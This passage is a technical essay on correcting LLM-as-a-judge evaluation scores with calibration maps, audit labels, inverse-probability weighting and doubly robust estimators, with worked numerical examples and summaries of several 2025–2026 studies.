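In the Arena experiment, Landesberg and Narayan learned the map on a base policy and tested it on four others. The clone, the larger model and the policy with the unusual prompt passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The current documentation of *CJE*, the software package that implements their method, shows the same policy failing an audit with 50 labels per policy.

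The three passes are credible mainly because the experiment had oracle scores for every answer, so Landesberg and Narayan could compare the estimates with the full averages. The typical error was only two or three points. The clone was nearly certain to pass, since it differed from the base policy only in its random seed. The failure was easy to detect. In the running example, fewer than 20 labels would give an 80% chance of catching a 31-point bias.

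They say that the failure did not affect the ranking, because the unhelpful policy's "corrected value" of about 0.48 was well below the others at about 0.75. If 0.48 includes the correction, the map's uncorrected estimate was about 0.79, which would have ranked the unhelpful policy first. The map's high ranking accuracy makes it more likely that 0.48 is the uncorrected estimate and that the true value is nearer 0.17.

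Their second experiment used MBPP, a collection of programming problems, with unit tests as the oracle and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The base policy, GPT-4o with a standard prompt, solved 87.4% of the problems.

| Policy | Solved | Difference from base | Average residual | Transport test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | −0.2 points | Not reported | Pass |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | 0 | Not reported | Pass |
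| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −6.5 points | −6.5 points | Fail |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −31.4 points | −28.0 points | Fail |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute GPT-4o mini's failure to the model grading its own work, and they sensibly warn against using a model as its own judge without an audit. But the table suggests a simpler explanation. GPT-4o mini's average residual equals its entire difference from the base policy, and a map that ignored the judge and predicted 87.4% for everything would have produced the same residual.

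Landesberg and Narayan put the judge's J on code correctness at 0.05, where 0 is guessing, so its scores carried very little information. A map based on such a weak judge gives nearly the same prediction for every answer, so it will fail on any policy that is much better or worse than the base. Self-preference may also have contributed, but separating its effect from the judge's weakness would require testing GPT-4o mini with a different judge, or a different model of similar ability with the same judge. The two passes show little because both policies were almost exactly as good as the base, so a nearly constant prediction was enough to pass.

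Three of the eight tests in the two experiments failed. Two of the failures came from policies designed to be bad, and the third may reflect a weak judge. These results are good evidence that the test detects gross failures, but we can't infer much from them about how often a map fails to transfer between two ordinary versions of a product.

### Independent evidence from 2026

Other studies suggest that a judge's error rates can differ even between ordinary models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested two judges on answers to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions from two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a similar gap. When the study used one set of error rates for both models, one of the comparisons confidently favoured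 the wrong model.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied a more common decision, whether to replace a software agent with its next version. The main dataset covered 35 coding agents, 20 pairs of versions and 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code changes by running tests. All three judges made errors that depended on which agent wrote the code, even after Li accounted for the task and whether the code worked. The judges accepted failed code more often when it came from more capable agents.

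Reusing the old version's error rates to correct the new version's score raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of the reason is that, as Li shows, if the judge's error rates change, the Rogan–Gladen formula divides the resulting bias by the old version's J, which makes it larger. About a quarter of the bootstrap ratios in this analysis were undefined, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

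Both studies reused sensitivity and specificity, while Landesberg and Narayan reuse a calibration map, so neither result replicates the Arena test. If a pass/fail judge is imperfect, two policies of different quality cannot share both the same error rates and the same map, so a change in error rates does not by itself show that the map has failed. For example, if the running example's map holds exactly for a policy with only 40% good answers, the judge must pass 29% of that policy's answers, and the judge's sensitivity must be 52%, compared with 83% in the original pool.

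The evidence on whether maps transfer is mixed. Li cites GAUGE (Bodhwani and colleagues, 2026), in which recalibration did not transfer between customer-service agents. Li also cites a study by Huang (2026), in which calibration improved weak judges' predictions even for agents left out of the calibration data. Better predictions can still be biased on average. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether maps transfer between subject areas and points out that earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested this.

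A team comparing successive versions should therefore not infer from the Arena results that transport is normal. Li's findings support auditing current outputs rather than trusting the judge or reusing an old calibration, although the study's code is still awaiting independent human review.

### How many labels an audit needs

Landesberg and Narayan recommend about 50 to 200 audit labels per policy. The table shows what audits of that size can do in the running example, where each label is either good or bad.

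| Audit labels | Chance of detecting rule B's 10-point bias | Smallest bias detected 80% of the time | 95% margin for the average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34% | 18 points | ±12.5 points |
| 100 | 59% | 13 points | ±8.8 points |
| 200 | 87% | 9 points | ±6.2 points |

With 50 labels, rule B's map passes about two times in three. An 80% chance of catching it requires about 164 labels. GPT-4o mini's bias on MBPP is smaller, at 6.5 points. If the residuals there varied about as much as the test results themselves, an audit of 50 labels would have missed that bias about four times in five, and an audit of 200 about one time in three.

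A pass means only that zero is among the values compatible with the data. It doesn't show that the bias is zero, or even small. If 50 labels give an average residual of exactly zero, the 95% interval still runs from −12.5 to +12.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* makes the same point about J, calling an interval that includes zero "necessary, but not sufficient" for sharing calibration. In its mathematics data, the interval for the gap in Mistral Large's J between the two models ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero but also a very large difference.

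To show that a bias is small, evaluators need an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin, the largest bias they could tolerate. They then conclude that the map is good enough only if the 90% confidence interval for the average residual lies entirely within that margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a bias that is too high and one against a bias that is too low. If the true bias is zero, the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of success is about

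m = 8.56 × Var(Y − f) / margin²

The variance of the residuals in the running example is 0.202 when the map is correct. Showing that the bias is within 5 points therefore takes about 690 labels, and within 2 points about 4,300. Both require more labels if the map has a small, tolerable bias, because the interval is then centered closer to one edge of the margin.

An audit can need far fewer labels when they are graded rather than good/bad. If the oracle gives scores from 0 to 1 and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.45, all these requirements fall by a factor of about five. An audit of 200 could then show that a bias is within 5 points, though not within 2. Landesberg and Narayan's recommendation suits graded labels better, but a team should calculate its own audit size from a pilot.

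The *CJE* package now includes a tool for planning audit size, and its verdicts include "inconclusive" and "not checked" as well as pass and fail. It can also report how large a calibration error would have to be to erase the difference between two policies, which is a good way to choose a margin. If an error of 4 points would change the decision, an audit that can only rule out errors above 12 points is too small.

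### Test and reuse, or always correct

A team with a random audit sample can also correct the map's estimate after every audit, without waiting for a failed test. By the identity, adding the average residual to the estimate removes the map's bias, whatever its size, because the map's errors, both systematic and due to chance, cancel between the two terms on average. This is the augmented estimator with a map learned elsewhere. The correction adds the audit's sampling error, which is about 6.4 points with 50 labels and 3.2 with 200. Always correcting is therefore more accurate than reusing the map when the map's bias is larger than the audit's standard error.

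Testing first and correcting only after a failure is a compromise between the two. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each policy in percentage points, ignoring the map's chance error.

| Strategy | Unbiased map, 50 labels | Unbiased map, 200 labels | Rule B's map, 50 labels | Rule B's map, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reuse the map | 0 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct only after a fail | 3.4 | 1.7 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
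| Always correct | 6.4 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Testing first works well when the map is unbiased. When the map has a moderate bias and the audit is small, testing first is hardly better than never testing, because the test usually misses the bias. Always correcting has the same typical error in both cases, so the team can state that error without knowing which case applies.

The reported confidence intervals differ even more. Suppose the team uses 50 audit labels with rule B's map. If the test passes, the team reports the map's estimate with its original interval, 65.9% ± 3.5 points, and if it fails, the team reports the corrected estimate with a new interval. Over many audits, only about 32% of these "95%" intervals would contain the true value, compared with about 95% if the team always corrected the estimate.

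Reporting the corrected interval only when a map passes changes how often that interval contains the true value. A map passes when the interval for its average residual includes zero. If the true bias is zero, every interval reported after a pass therefore contains the true value. If the true bias is more than twice the interval's margin, no interval can contain both zero and the true bias, so every interval reported after a pass misses the true value. For rule B's map and an audit of 200, the corrected interval contains the true value in about 80% of the audits that the map passes.

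Landesberg and Narayan mention adding the average residual only for maps that have failed. Even then, they prefer to recalibrate on the new policy or withhold claims about its level, because the correction "only fixes the mean". That is a good reason not to trust the corrected map for subgroups or individual answers, but a weak reason to withhold a level claim, which is a claim about the mean. If the audit is too small to support a useful claim, the corrected interval will be wide.

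*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general conditions under which a randomised audit works without a correct model of the judge or a map that transports. Evaluators must know each item's chance of being audited, and that chance must be above zero. They must also draw the audits independently, have valid human labels, and make each item's prediction without using its own label.

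The strongest argument for reuse is cost. Correcting 20 policies with 200 labels each takes 4,000 labels, and the judge may then contribute little. In the running example, the corrected estimate from 50 audit labels has a margin of ±12.5 points, compared with ±13.8 from the labels alone. In Li's comparisons of agent versions, the judge narrowed the interval by only 5% when 80 tasks had labels. Always correcting also gives up the saving from sharing one set of labels among several policies. At Landesberg and Narayan's prices this saving is small, about $2.20 for five policies when grading everything would cost $55, but it grows with the price of a label.

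The choice therefore depends on how many policies the team has and how much it knows about them. The *CJE* documentation advises labelling a random slice of each policy when there are only a few, with at least 20 labels per policy. For many similar policies, it suggests pooling the labels and auditing the reuse. *CJE*'s intervals for policies without their own labels assume transport, and the software prints this assumption in its output.

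A team that has paid for a policy's audit labels has little reason to leave them out of the estimate. It should decide before the audit to add the average residual to the estimate whatever the result, and report the transport test alongside. It can then use an equivalence test, with a margin fixed in advance, to decide whether the next policy of the same kind needs as large an audit.

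## Which corrections work when labels are not a random sample?

A team can sometimes still use labels that are not a random sample. If labelling depended only on features the team recorded, the team can adjust for them. If labelling depended on whether the answer was good, that adjustment fails, though another method may work. If nobody knows what labelling depended on, the team has to label a random sample of the unlabelled answers or report a range.

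### Weighting by the labelling probability

One way to adjust for recorded features is to add them to the calibration map, as a team could do with length under rule B, which labels 9% of short answers and 1% of long ones. *Inverse-probability weighting* also works, and it needs neither a map nor a judge. Each labelled item counts 1/e times, where e is its labelling probability:

estimate = (sum of Y/e) / (sum of 1/e), both over the labelled items

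Under rule B, each labelled short answer represents about 11 answers, and each labelled long one represents 100. The slice contains 270 good short answers, which represent 3,000, and 26 good long ones, which represent 2,600. The estimate is therefore 5,600 good answers out of 10,000, or 56%.

The price is precision, because the 50 long answers carry half the total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

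(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² / (450 × 11.1² + 50 × 100²) ≈ 180

The 500 labels therefore carry about as much information as 180 random ones. The 95% margin is ±7.3 points, while 500 random labels would give ±4.4 without using the judge.

Some versions of the formula divide by the number of items in the pool instead of the sum of the weights. These versions are also right on average, but less stable. If the lottery picks 60 long answers instead of the expected 50, those answers count as 6,000 when only 5,000 exist. Under rule B, dividing by the pool size gives a margin of about ±10.5 points.

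A team can also use the weights to fit the map. Without them, Rule B's score-only map assigns 85.5% to a pass because most labelled passes are short. Refitting the map with each label weighted by 1/e gives the correct rates, 71.5% for a pass and 27.1% for a fail.

### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust estimator* uses both a map and weights. It averages the map over the whole pool and then adds the weighted residuals:

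estimate = average of f(S, X) over all n items + (1/n) × sum of (Y − f(S, X))/e over the labelled items

When every item has the same labelling probability, this is the augmented estimator for random labels. "Doubly robust" means the estimate is correct in large samples if either the map or the labelling probabilities are correct, provided labels are missing at random given the recorded features.

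To see why, take items of one kind, with a true average label of μ. The map predicts f for them. Their true labelling probability is e, but the team believes it is ê. A fraction e of these items gets a label, and each labelled one adds its residual divided by ê. The average contribution per item is then

f + (e/ê) × (μ − f)

If ê equals e, the two f terms cancel and leave μ, even if the map f is inaccurate. If f equals μ, the residuals average zero, even if the team divides them by a wrong ê.

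Under Rule B, the score-only map gives 65.9%, but adding the weighted residuals, which average −9.9 points, brings the estimate back to 56%. If the team instead uses the map with score and length but wrongly assumes that every answer had a 5% chance of being labeled, the residuals average zero in each group and the estimate is again 56%. If it makes both mistakes, using the score-only map and assuming a 5% chance, the estimate stays at 65.9%.

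Subtracting μ from the expression above gives the bias for items of one kind:

bias = (e/ê − 1) × (μ − f)

The two errors multiply, so when both are small, the error in the estimate is much smaller. If the true labelling probabilities are 10% higher than the team believes and the map is 10 points too high, the estimate is off by only 1 point. Evaluators can therefore estimate both the probabilities and the map with flexible machine learning models that would be too inaccurate to rely on separately.

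The choice of map still affects precision. These are the results for rule B's 500 labels when the team knows the labelling probabilities:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted labels, no judge | 56% | ±7.3 points |
| Map using score and length | 56% | ±6.8 points |
| Rule B's score-only map plus weighted residuals | 56% | ±7.5 points |
| Raw judge score plus weighted residuals | 56% | ±8.6 points |

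Combining a poor map with good weights is slightly less precise here than using the weights alone. The combination mainly protects a team that is unsure of its map or its labelling probabilities.

Standard prediction-powered inference lacks this protection because, as Song and colleagues explain, it uses the same labelling probability for every item. They describe several 2025 extensions that let the probability vary. The version by Kluger and colleagues requires known probabilities, while the one by Testa and colleagues allows estimated probabilities and gives valid intervals if either the labelling model or the outcome model is correct. Both assume that labels are missing at random and that every kind of item can get a label. Song and colleagues also note that, when labelling varies with features, averaging the predictions over all items is simpler and more efficient than averaging them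 over only the unlabelled items.

*A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) proposes another extension, which allows different items to lack different entries. It could therefore handle answers for which the team had also lost some recorded features. The method relies on the same two assumptions. In large samples, it is at least as precise as weighting the complete records, even when the predictions are poor.

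Sometimes privacy rules prevent a team from seeing the unlabelled records. Yu and colleagues show that a doubly robust estimate needs only the feature averages from the unlabelled pool. A confidence interval also requires the averages of the features' squares and products. At least one of the two models, for outcomes or for labelling, must still be correct.

### Labelling unevenly on purpose

Since weighting removes the bias, a team can deliberately label some kinds of item more often than others. A script computes each item's labelling probability from its recorded score and features, randomly selects the item with that probability, and saves the probability. An item with probability e is labelled a fraction e of the time and gets weight 1/e, so on average it counts once. The team knows the weights exactly and does not need a correct map. Landesberg and Narayan allow for this design, for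 example to get more labels on prompts where the judge is uncertain, by replacing the constant labelling share in their estimator with each item's own probability.

If every label costs the same, the best labelling probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the residuals among similar items. In the running example, that means labelling 3.5% of the short passes, which are 90% good and so fairly predictable, and 5.8% of the long passes, which are 60% good. 500 labels chosen this way are only as informative as about 516 spread evenly over the four groups. Uneven labelling helps more when the map can predict most labels with near certainty. If 90% of answers were 99% good and the other 10% were 50% good, uneven labelling would cut the number of labels needed by about 43%.

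Every answer needs a nonzero probability of being labeled, because weights cannot replace labels that do not exist. Very small probabilities are also dangerous, because they give single labels too much weight. In a pool of 10,000 answers, a label sampled with probability one in a thousand represents 1,000 answers, or a tenth of the pool, and a surprising verdict on it could move the estimate by several points. A sensible design therefore sets a minimum probability for every answer.

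*M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes *active inference*, in which an investigator with a prediction model and a limited budget chooses strategically what to label. In adaptive versions, the investigator goes through the items in order and decides whether to label each one based on the earlier ones. The draws are then not independent, so these methods compute their intervals with theory for dependent sequences.

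### Selection combined with a change of population

Labels may be selective and also come from the wrong population. Suppose the March policy wrote 8,000 short answers and 2,000 long ones, and the team labelled 5% of the short and 10% of the long. In June, half the answers are short. To estimate June's quality, the weight has to correct for both differences:

weight = (share of such items in June / share in March) / labelling probability

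This gives a weight of 0.625/0.05 = 12.5 for a short answer and 2.5/0.10 = 25 for a long one. If 60% of the short answers and 52% of the long ones are good in both months, the weighted estimate is 56%, which is correct for June. Correcting only for uneven labelling gives 58.4%, which is March's quality. Correcting only for the change in length gives 54.7%. The unweighted average is 57.3%, which is closer to 56% than 58.4% is, so correcting only one bias can leave a larger error than correcting neither.

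*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) makes the choice of population explicit by providing separate estimators for the labelled population, the unlabelled population and the two combined. Under rule B, the true shares of good answers in those populations are 59.2%, 55.8% and 56%. The framework also covers true and false positive rates, so a team could use it to estimate a pass/fail judge's error rates as well as a policy's quality.

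Ulichney and Coston derive a doubly robust method for labels that are both selective and from another population. It estimates the average loss of a fixed prediction model in a new population where no outcomes are available. With the judge's score as the prediction and its distance from the oracle label as the loss, the same method would estimate the judge's average error on a new policy. It makes four assumptions:

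- Among source items with the same recorded features, labelling does not depend on the outcome.
- Items with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations.
- Every kind of source item has some chance of a label.
- No kind of item is vastly more common in the target than in the source.

They tested the method on intensive-care records from several US hospitals. In one experiment, they used real patient features but simulated the outcomes and the labelling, so they knew the correct answer. They trained a prediction model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients. The combined method had the least bias at all three. Its total error was also among the lowest, but methods that corrected only one problem did about as well at some hospitals.

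A second experiment used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The methods sometimes disagreed substantially, but nobody could check which was right without the other patients' results. The first assumption is also doubtful here, since a doctor may order a test because of something not in the record.

Ulichney and Coston also broke their assumptions one at a time in simulations. When an unrecorded variable affected both labelling and outcomes, every method became more biased as the variable's influence grew. The same happened when the relation between features and outcomes changed in the target. For a judge, this second problem is a failure of transport. It is common enough between policies that a team should still audit some target labels.

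### When the team has to estimate the weights

The weights in the March example depend only on length. When labelling may depend on anything in a text, the team has to estimate far more complicated weights. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. They want to estimate the average human rating in a target population when the available raters and texts come from a different population and some raters drop out. Their judge is a language model told to rate as a person with given characteristics would, and they use its ratings as an input to the map.

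Guerdan and colleagues assume that raters and texts with the same recorded characteristics produce the same distribution of ratings in both populations. They simulated shifts and dropout in three datasets: a fully synthetic one, one with real conversations from PRISM and ratings from GPT-5 instead of humans, and one with conversations and human ratings from DICES, a safety dataset. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true average.

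| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of available ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI (a recalibrated version of PPI++) | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The last two rows use the same formula but estimate the weights differently. The usual approach estimates how much more common an item is in the target than in the source, estimates its chance of getting a rating, and divides the first number by the second. When the chance is small, a small error in it produces a large error in the weight. The better method learns the weight β as a single function that minimises

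(average of β² over source items, counting unrated ones as 0) − 2 × (average of β over target items)

For one kind of item with source share p, target share q and rating probability π, the method chooses the weight β that minimizes πpβ² − 2qβ. The minimum is at β = q/(πp), which is the required weight, and the method does not need to estimate π separately.

Weighting alone was off by about 25 points on PRISM's 100-point scale, while a plain average of the available ratings was off by 1.3. The paper's formula divides by the number of source items instead of the sum of the weights, so estimated weights that were too small or too large overall would make the estimate too small or too large. This may explain part of the error. Even the best method fell short of 95% on DICES, the only dataset with human ratings, so double robustness may not be enough when both parts are hard to estimate.

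Landesberg and Narayan had a similar problem when they reweighted one policy's logged answers to represent other policies. They computed the weights from each policy's probability of producing each answer. After smoothing, the effective sample size was above 80%, but the method ordered only 47% of policy pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. The base policy had rarely produced answers typical of the other policies, and smoothing the weights could not supply them. The probabilities were also unreliable. Even for the clone, whose weights should all have been equal, the effective sample size before smoothing was 26% instead of 100%.

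A high effective sample size shows only that the estimate doesn't depend mostly on a few items. Generating new answers from the new policy and scoring those is safer, if the policy is still available. In the same experiment, averaging the map over such answers ordered about 94% of the pairs correctly, and a doubly robust version that also used the logged answers did no better.

### When labelling depended on the outcome

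Rule C labels 10% of bad answers and 2% of good ones, and no weights based on score and length can remove the resulting bias. The score-only map gives 24%, but the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives the correct 56% because this selection doesn't change the judge's error rates. In the labeled slice, the judge passed 93 of the 112 good answers (83%) and failed 255 of the 440 bad ones (58%), the same rates as in the whole pool.

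Under rule B, the correction gives 80%. Most of the labelled bad answers are short, and the judge catches seven in eight short bad answers but only one in three long ones. Its specificity is therefore 81% on the labelled answers but only 58% overall.

Neither approach is generally safer. A map assumes that a passed answer is as likely to be good in the labelled slice as in the pool. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's pass rate on good answers and its fail rate on bad ones are the same in both. How the labels were collected usually suggests which assumption is more plausible. If a script chose items by their score, a map is suitable. If someone gathered known successes and known failures, Rogan–Gladen is the better choice, as long as they did not favour easy or obvious cases.

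Landesberg and Narayan tested both approaches under this kind of selection, using their Arena preference pairs. In the test set, the first answer won about 51% of the time. They changed that share in the calibration set but not in the test set.

| First answer's share of wins in calibration set | Bias of the calibration map |
|---|---|
| 30% | −0.14 |
| 70% | +0.14 |

The average size of Rogan–Gladen's bias stayed below 0.007 throughout. The map's bias grew in proportion to the mismatch and was about 70% of it, which makes sense for a judge that is neither useless nor perfect. A map based on a useless judge would repeat the calibration set's share of wins, so its bias would equal the entire mismatch, while a map based on a perfect judge would have no bias.

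When the shares matched, the map had a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen. On these figures, the map loses its advantage once the calibration set's share of wins is off by roughly four or five percentage points. The experiment changed only the balance of outcomes, which is the kind of selection Rogan–Gladen can handle. It does not show how the correction would perform if labelling depended on the score or on length.

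Applying Rogan–Gladen separately to short and long answers works under rule B, where it gives 60% for the short answers and 52% for the long ones, both correct. It would also work if users complained more about long bad answers than short bad ones, provided that nothing else about an answer affected complaints. The margin is wide because the judge grades long answers poorly, with a J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of only 0.26. With rule B's 500 labels, the margin is about ±21 points, three times that of the map with score and length. The method fails under rule A, because labelling there depends on the score.

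### Labelling a random part of the rest

If a team does not know why some items got labels, it can treat the labelled items as a finished group and draw a random sample from the others. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this for postal surveys in 1946, in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys*. Researchers would post a questionnaire to everyone in the sample and then interview a random subset of those who did not reply. For a pool of answers of which a fraction p already has labels,

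estimate = p × (average of existing labels) + (1 − p) × (average of follow-up labels)

This method makes no assumption about how the first labels were chosen. Under rule D, reviewers label 5% of every group but are five times as likely to pick a bad answer as a good one. Of the 500 answers already labeled, 28% are good, while a follow-up sample of the remaining 9,500 would be about 57% good. The combined estimate is 0.05 × 28% + 0.95 × 57%, or about 56%.

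With 100 follow-up labels, the margin is ±9.2 points. A random sample of 100 from the whole pool, ignoring the existing labels, would give ±9.7. The 500 selective labels narrow the margin only slightly because they cover just 5% of the pool, and the estimate for the other 95% still depends on the follow-up. If reviewers had already labelled half the pool, 200 follow-up labels would give a margin of about ±3.5 points.

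The map learned from the old labels is about 28 points too low on average, but it still predicts that short passes are better than long fails. The team can also use this map in the doubly robust formula and compute the average residual from the follow-up sample alone. The map's bias then cancels, and its predictions of which answers are better narrow the margin from ±9.2 to ±8.2 points.

The follow-up must be nearly complete. If 20 of the 100 verdicts never arrive, they represent 19% of the pool, so the estimate could be anywhere in a range 19 points wide even before chance error. Drawing 50 items and labeling them all is therefore better than drawing 100 and labeling the half that is easiest to label.

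### Reporting a range

Sometimes a follow-up is impossible, for example when the oracle label is what a user thought of an answer months ago. The team can still calculate a range for the pool's average without assuming anything about the unlabelled items, but with 5% of the pool labelled, that range is always 95 points wide, which is useless. To narrow it, the team has to assume a limit on how strongly labelling depended on the outcome.

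A convenient way to express such a limit is through odds, the number of good answers for every bad one. Among answers with the same score,

odds in the labelled slice = true odds × (labelling probability of good answers / labelling probability of bad answers)

Under rule C, the ratio is 2%/10%, or one fifth. Among labelled passes, 33.5% are good, which is odds of about 0.5. Dividing these odds by the ratio gives odds of about 2.5, which corresponds to the true rate of 71.5%. A team that knew the ratio could correct the map exactly. Usually, a team can only guess a plausible range for the ratio and check how much the estimate changes across it.

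Suppose 71.5% of the labeled passes and 27.1% of the labeled fails were good, and the team thinks selection could have doubled or halved the odds of a good outcome.

| Assumption about selection | Passes | Fails | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doubled the odds, so the true odds are half | 55.6% | 15.7% | 42% |
| It had no effect | 71.5% | 27.1% | 56% |
| It halved the odds, so the true odds are double | 83.4% | 42.6% | 69% |

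The range is 42% to 69%, which accounts for possible selection bias but not sampling error. If the rates come from 200 labels, adding 95% confidence margins at both ends widens the range to about 35% to 75%.

Such a range is reliable only if the assumed limit holds. Applying the same factor of two to rule B's score-only map gives 55% to 76%, which just includes the true 56%. Applying it to rule C's map gives 14% to 37%, which excludes the true value because the real factor was five. In Song and colleagues' housing-price simulations, expensive houses were two, five or ten times as likely to have a label, and the bias generally grew with the factor.

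Evidence about the labelling process can help a team choose the factor. Suppose two reviewers worked on randomly assigned answers. If selection at most doubled or halved the odds for each reviewer, the odds of a good answer at a given score would differ between the sets they labelled by at most a factor of four, apart from chance. A larger gap means a limit of two is too small for at least one reviewer. Recorded features give another benchmark. Leaving length out of the map under rule B changes the odds among passes by a factor of 2.3, so an unrecorded feature as influential as length could do the same. Adding length to the map hardly narrows the range for a given factor (from 42%–69% to 43%–69%), but it removes one reason to choose a large factor.

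A team that cannot defend any particular limit can calculate how much bias would change its decision. Suppose it will release the policy only if more than half the answers are good. Its estimate of 56% would fall to 50% if good answers were about 1.34 times as likely to get a label as bad ones. The team then has to judge whether its reviewers could have favoured good answers by that much.

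## What can recalibration not repair?

Recalibration moves a judge's average towards the average oracle label. If the oracle labels don't measure what the team cares about, the corrected estimate won't either. Even with a good oracle, a correct average can mislead a team that trains against the judge, looks for rare harm or acts on single verdicts.

### When the oracle label is the wrong target

Let Y* be the verdict that the team would reach with unlimited time and information. The error in a map's estimate then has two parts:

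E[Y*] − E[f(S, X)] = E[Y* − Y] + E[Y − f(S, X)]

A transport test measures the second part, and recalibration removes it. Neither affects the first part, however many labels the team buys, because both treat Y as the truth.

Landesberg and Narayan call the missing condition the *bridge assumption*, which requires the working oracle label to equal the ideal one on average for any given prompt and answer. They regard the choice of oracle as a governance matter outside their statistical method. A level claim about one policy requires less than the bridge assumption, because a reviewer's mistakes can cancel across answers. A ranking claim can still hold when there is a gap between Y and Y*, provided the gap is the same for every policy.

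Disagreement among raters does not bias the average label if the raters are a random sample of the people whose opinion counts. Suppose half of a product's users are beginners, who find 70% of its answers good, and half are experienced, who find 42% good. The average over users is 56%. If 80% of the volunteer raters are experienced, the average label is 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 70%, or about 48%. A recalibration map learned from those labels is about 8 points too low for the users, and an audit graded by the same volunteers would not detect the error. The team could give each beginner's label four times the weight, which restores 56% if the volunteers judge like other users with the same experience.

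Merging several verdicts into one label also changes the target. If 60% of users would accept an answer, one randomly chosen rater accepts it 60% of the time, a majority of three raters accepts it 65% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel almost always accepts it. Majority labels therefore measure how many answers most people accept, while the average of single verdicts measures how often a random person accepts a random answer. A team may want either measure but has to choose before collecting labels.

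A well-known example of a bad oracle comes from American healthcare. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) describes a model that helped select patients for a care programme by predicting their healthcare spending as a stand-in for need. The model predicted spending well for all groups. But Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk score, because unequal access to care had kept Black patients' spending down. Recalibrating on spending would not have helped. Mhasawade and colleagues warn that fitting a biased label more closely within each group can introduce unfairness with respect to the true outcome.

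A second measure, the number of chronic conditions, exposed the problem. If such a measure is connected to the group only through the true outcome, then two groups that have the same score but differ on the measure must also differ in the true outcome. Finding no difference on the measure is weaker evidence, because noise can hide a difference in the outcome. An evaluation team could treat two policies as the groups and check, for instance, whether users repeat their question more often after one policy's answers than after equally scored answers from the other.

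Some teams have experts score a few items and use a model to score the rest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated to their scores handled the other 39. The paper calls this a weakness, since its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model. If that model shares a bias with the judge, the two will agree on wrong answers.

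### Choosing the best answer by its score

Suppose a team generates 16 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest judge score. If score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.43, as in the running example, the kept answer's score will average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Its quality will average only 0.43 × 1.77, or 0.76, standard deviations above the mean.

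A correct calibration map predicts this gain exactly. In standard deviations, the map is f(s) = 0.43s, so it turns the average score of 1.77 into 0.76. The choice depends only on the score, as under rule A, so it doesn't change the relation between score and quality. A team that mistook the raw score for quality would expect more than twice the real gain.

The map from judge scores to oracle labels still has to be estimated from labelled answers, and few of those have high scores. In a random sample of 200 labelled answers, only about eight would score more than 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, where nearly half of the kept answers lie. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers raises the average score of the kept answers to 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and about nine times in ten a random sample of 200 would contain no label that high. Checking the range of labelled scores would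 reveal this gap. The remedy is to treat "generate many and keep the best" as a separate policy and label a random sample of the answers it keeps.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and compared the scores with reference scores released with an earlier benchmark. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which every answer scored well or every answer scored badly, and that agreement doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

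Choosing by score gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have given. (In the normal example, that figure is 43%, the same as the correlation.) The judge picked the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

A recalibration map can be right on average across all answers and still be wrong when used to choose among answers to the same prompt. On Landesberg's figures, with score and quality each measured in standard deviations, quality rises by 0.47 for each unit of score across all answers, but by only about 0.23 among answers to the same prompt. A straight-line map learned across prompts would therefore predict about twice the real gain from selection. The choice depends on how an answer's score compares with the others for its prompt, which the map does not account for. Adding the prompt's average score to the map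 as a feature should remove most of the error.

Ties were another obstacle, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and two thirds of the pairs of answers tied. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, a random choice among them has an expected quality of 0.74. When the judge compared two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The 61% figure overstates the benefit, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Landesberg also reports that the gains did not always appear in stricter tests with four answers.

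### The surrogate paradox

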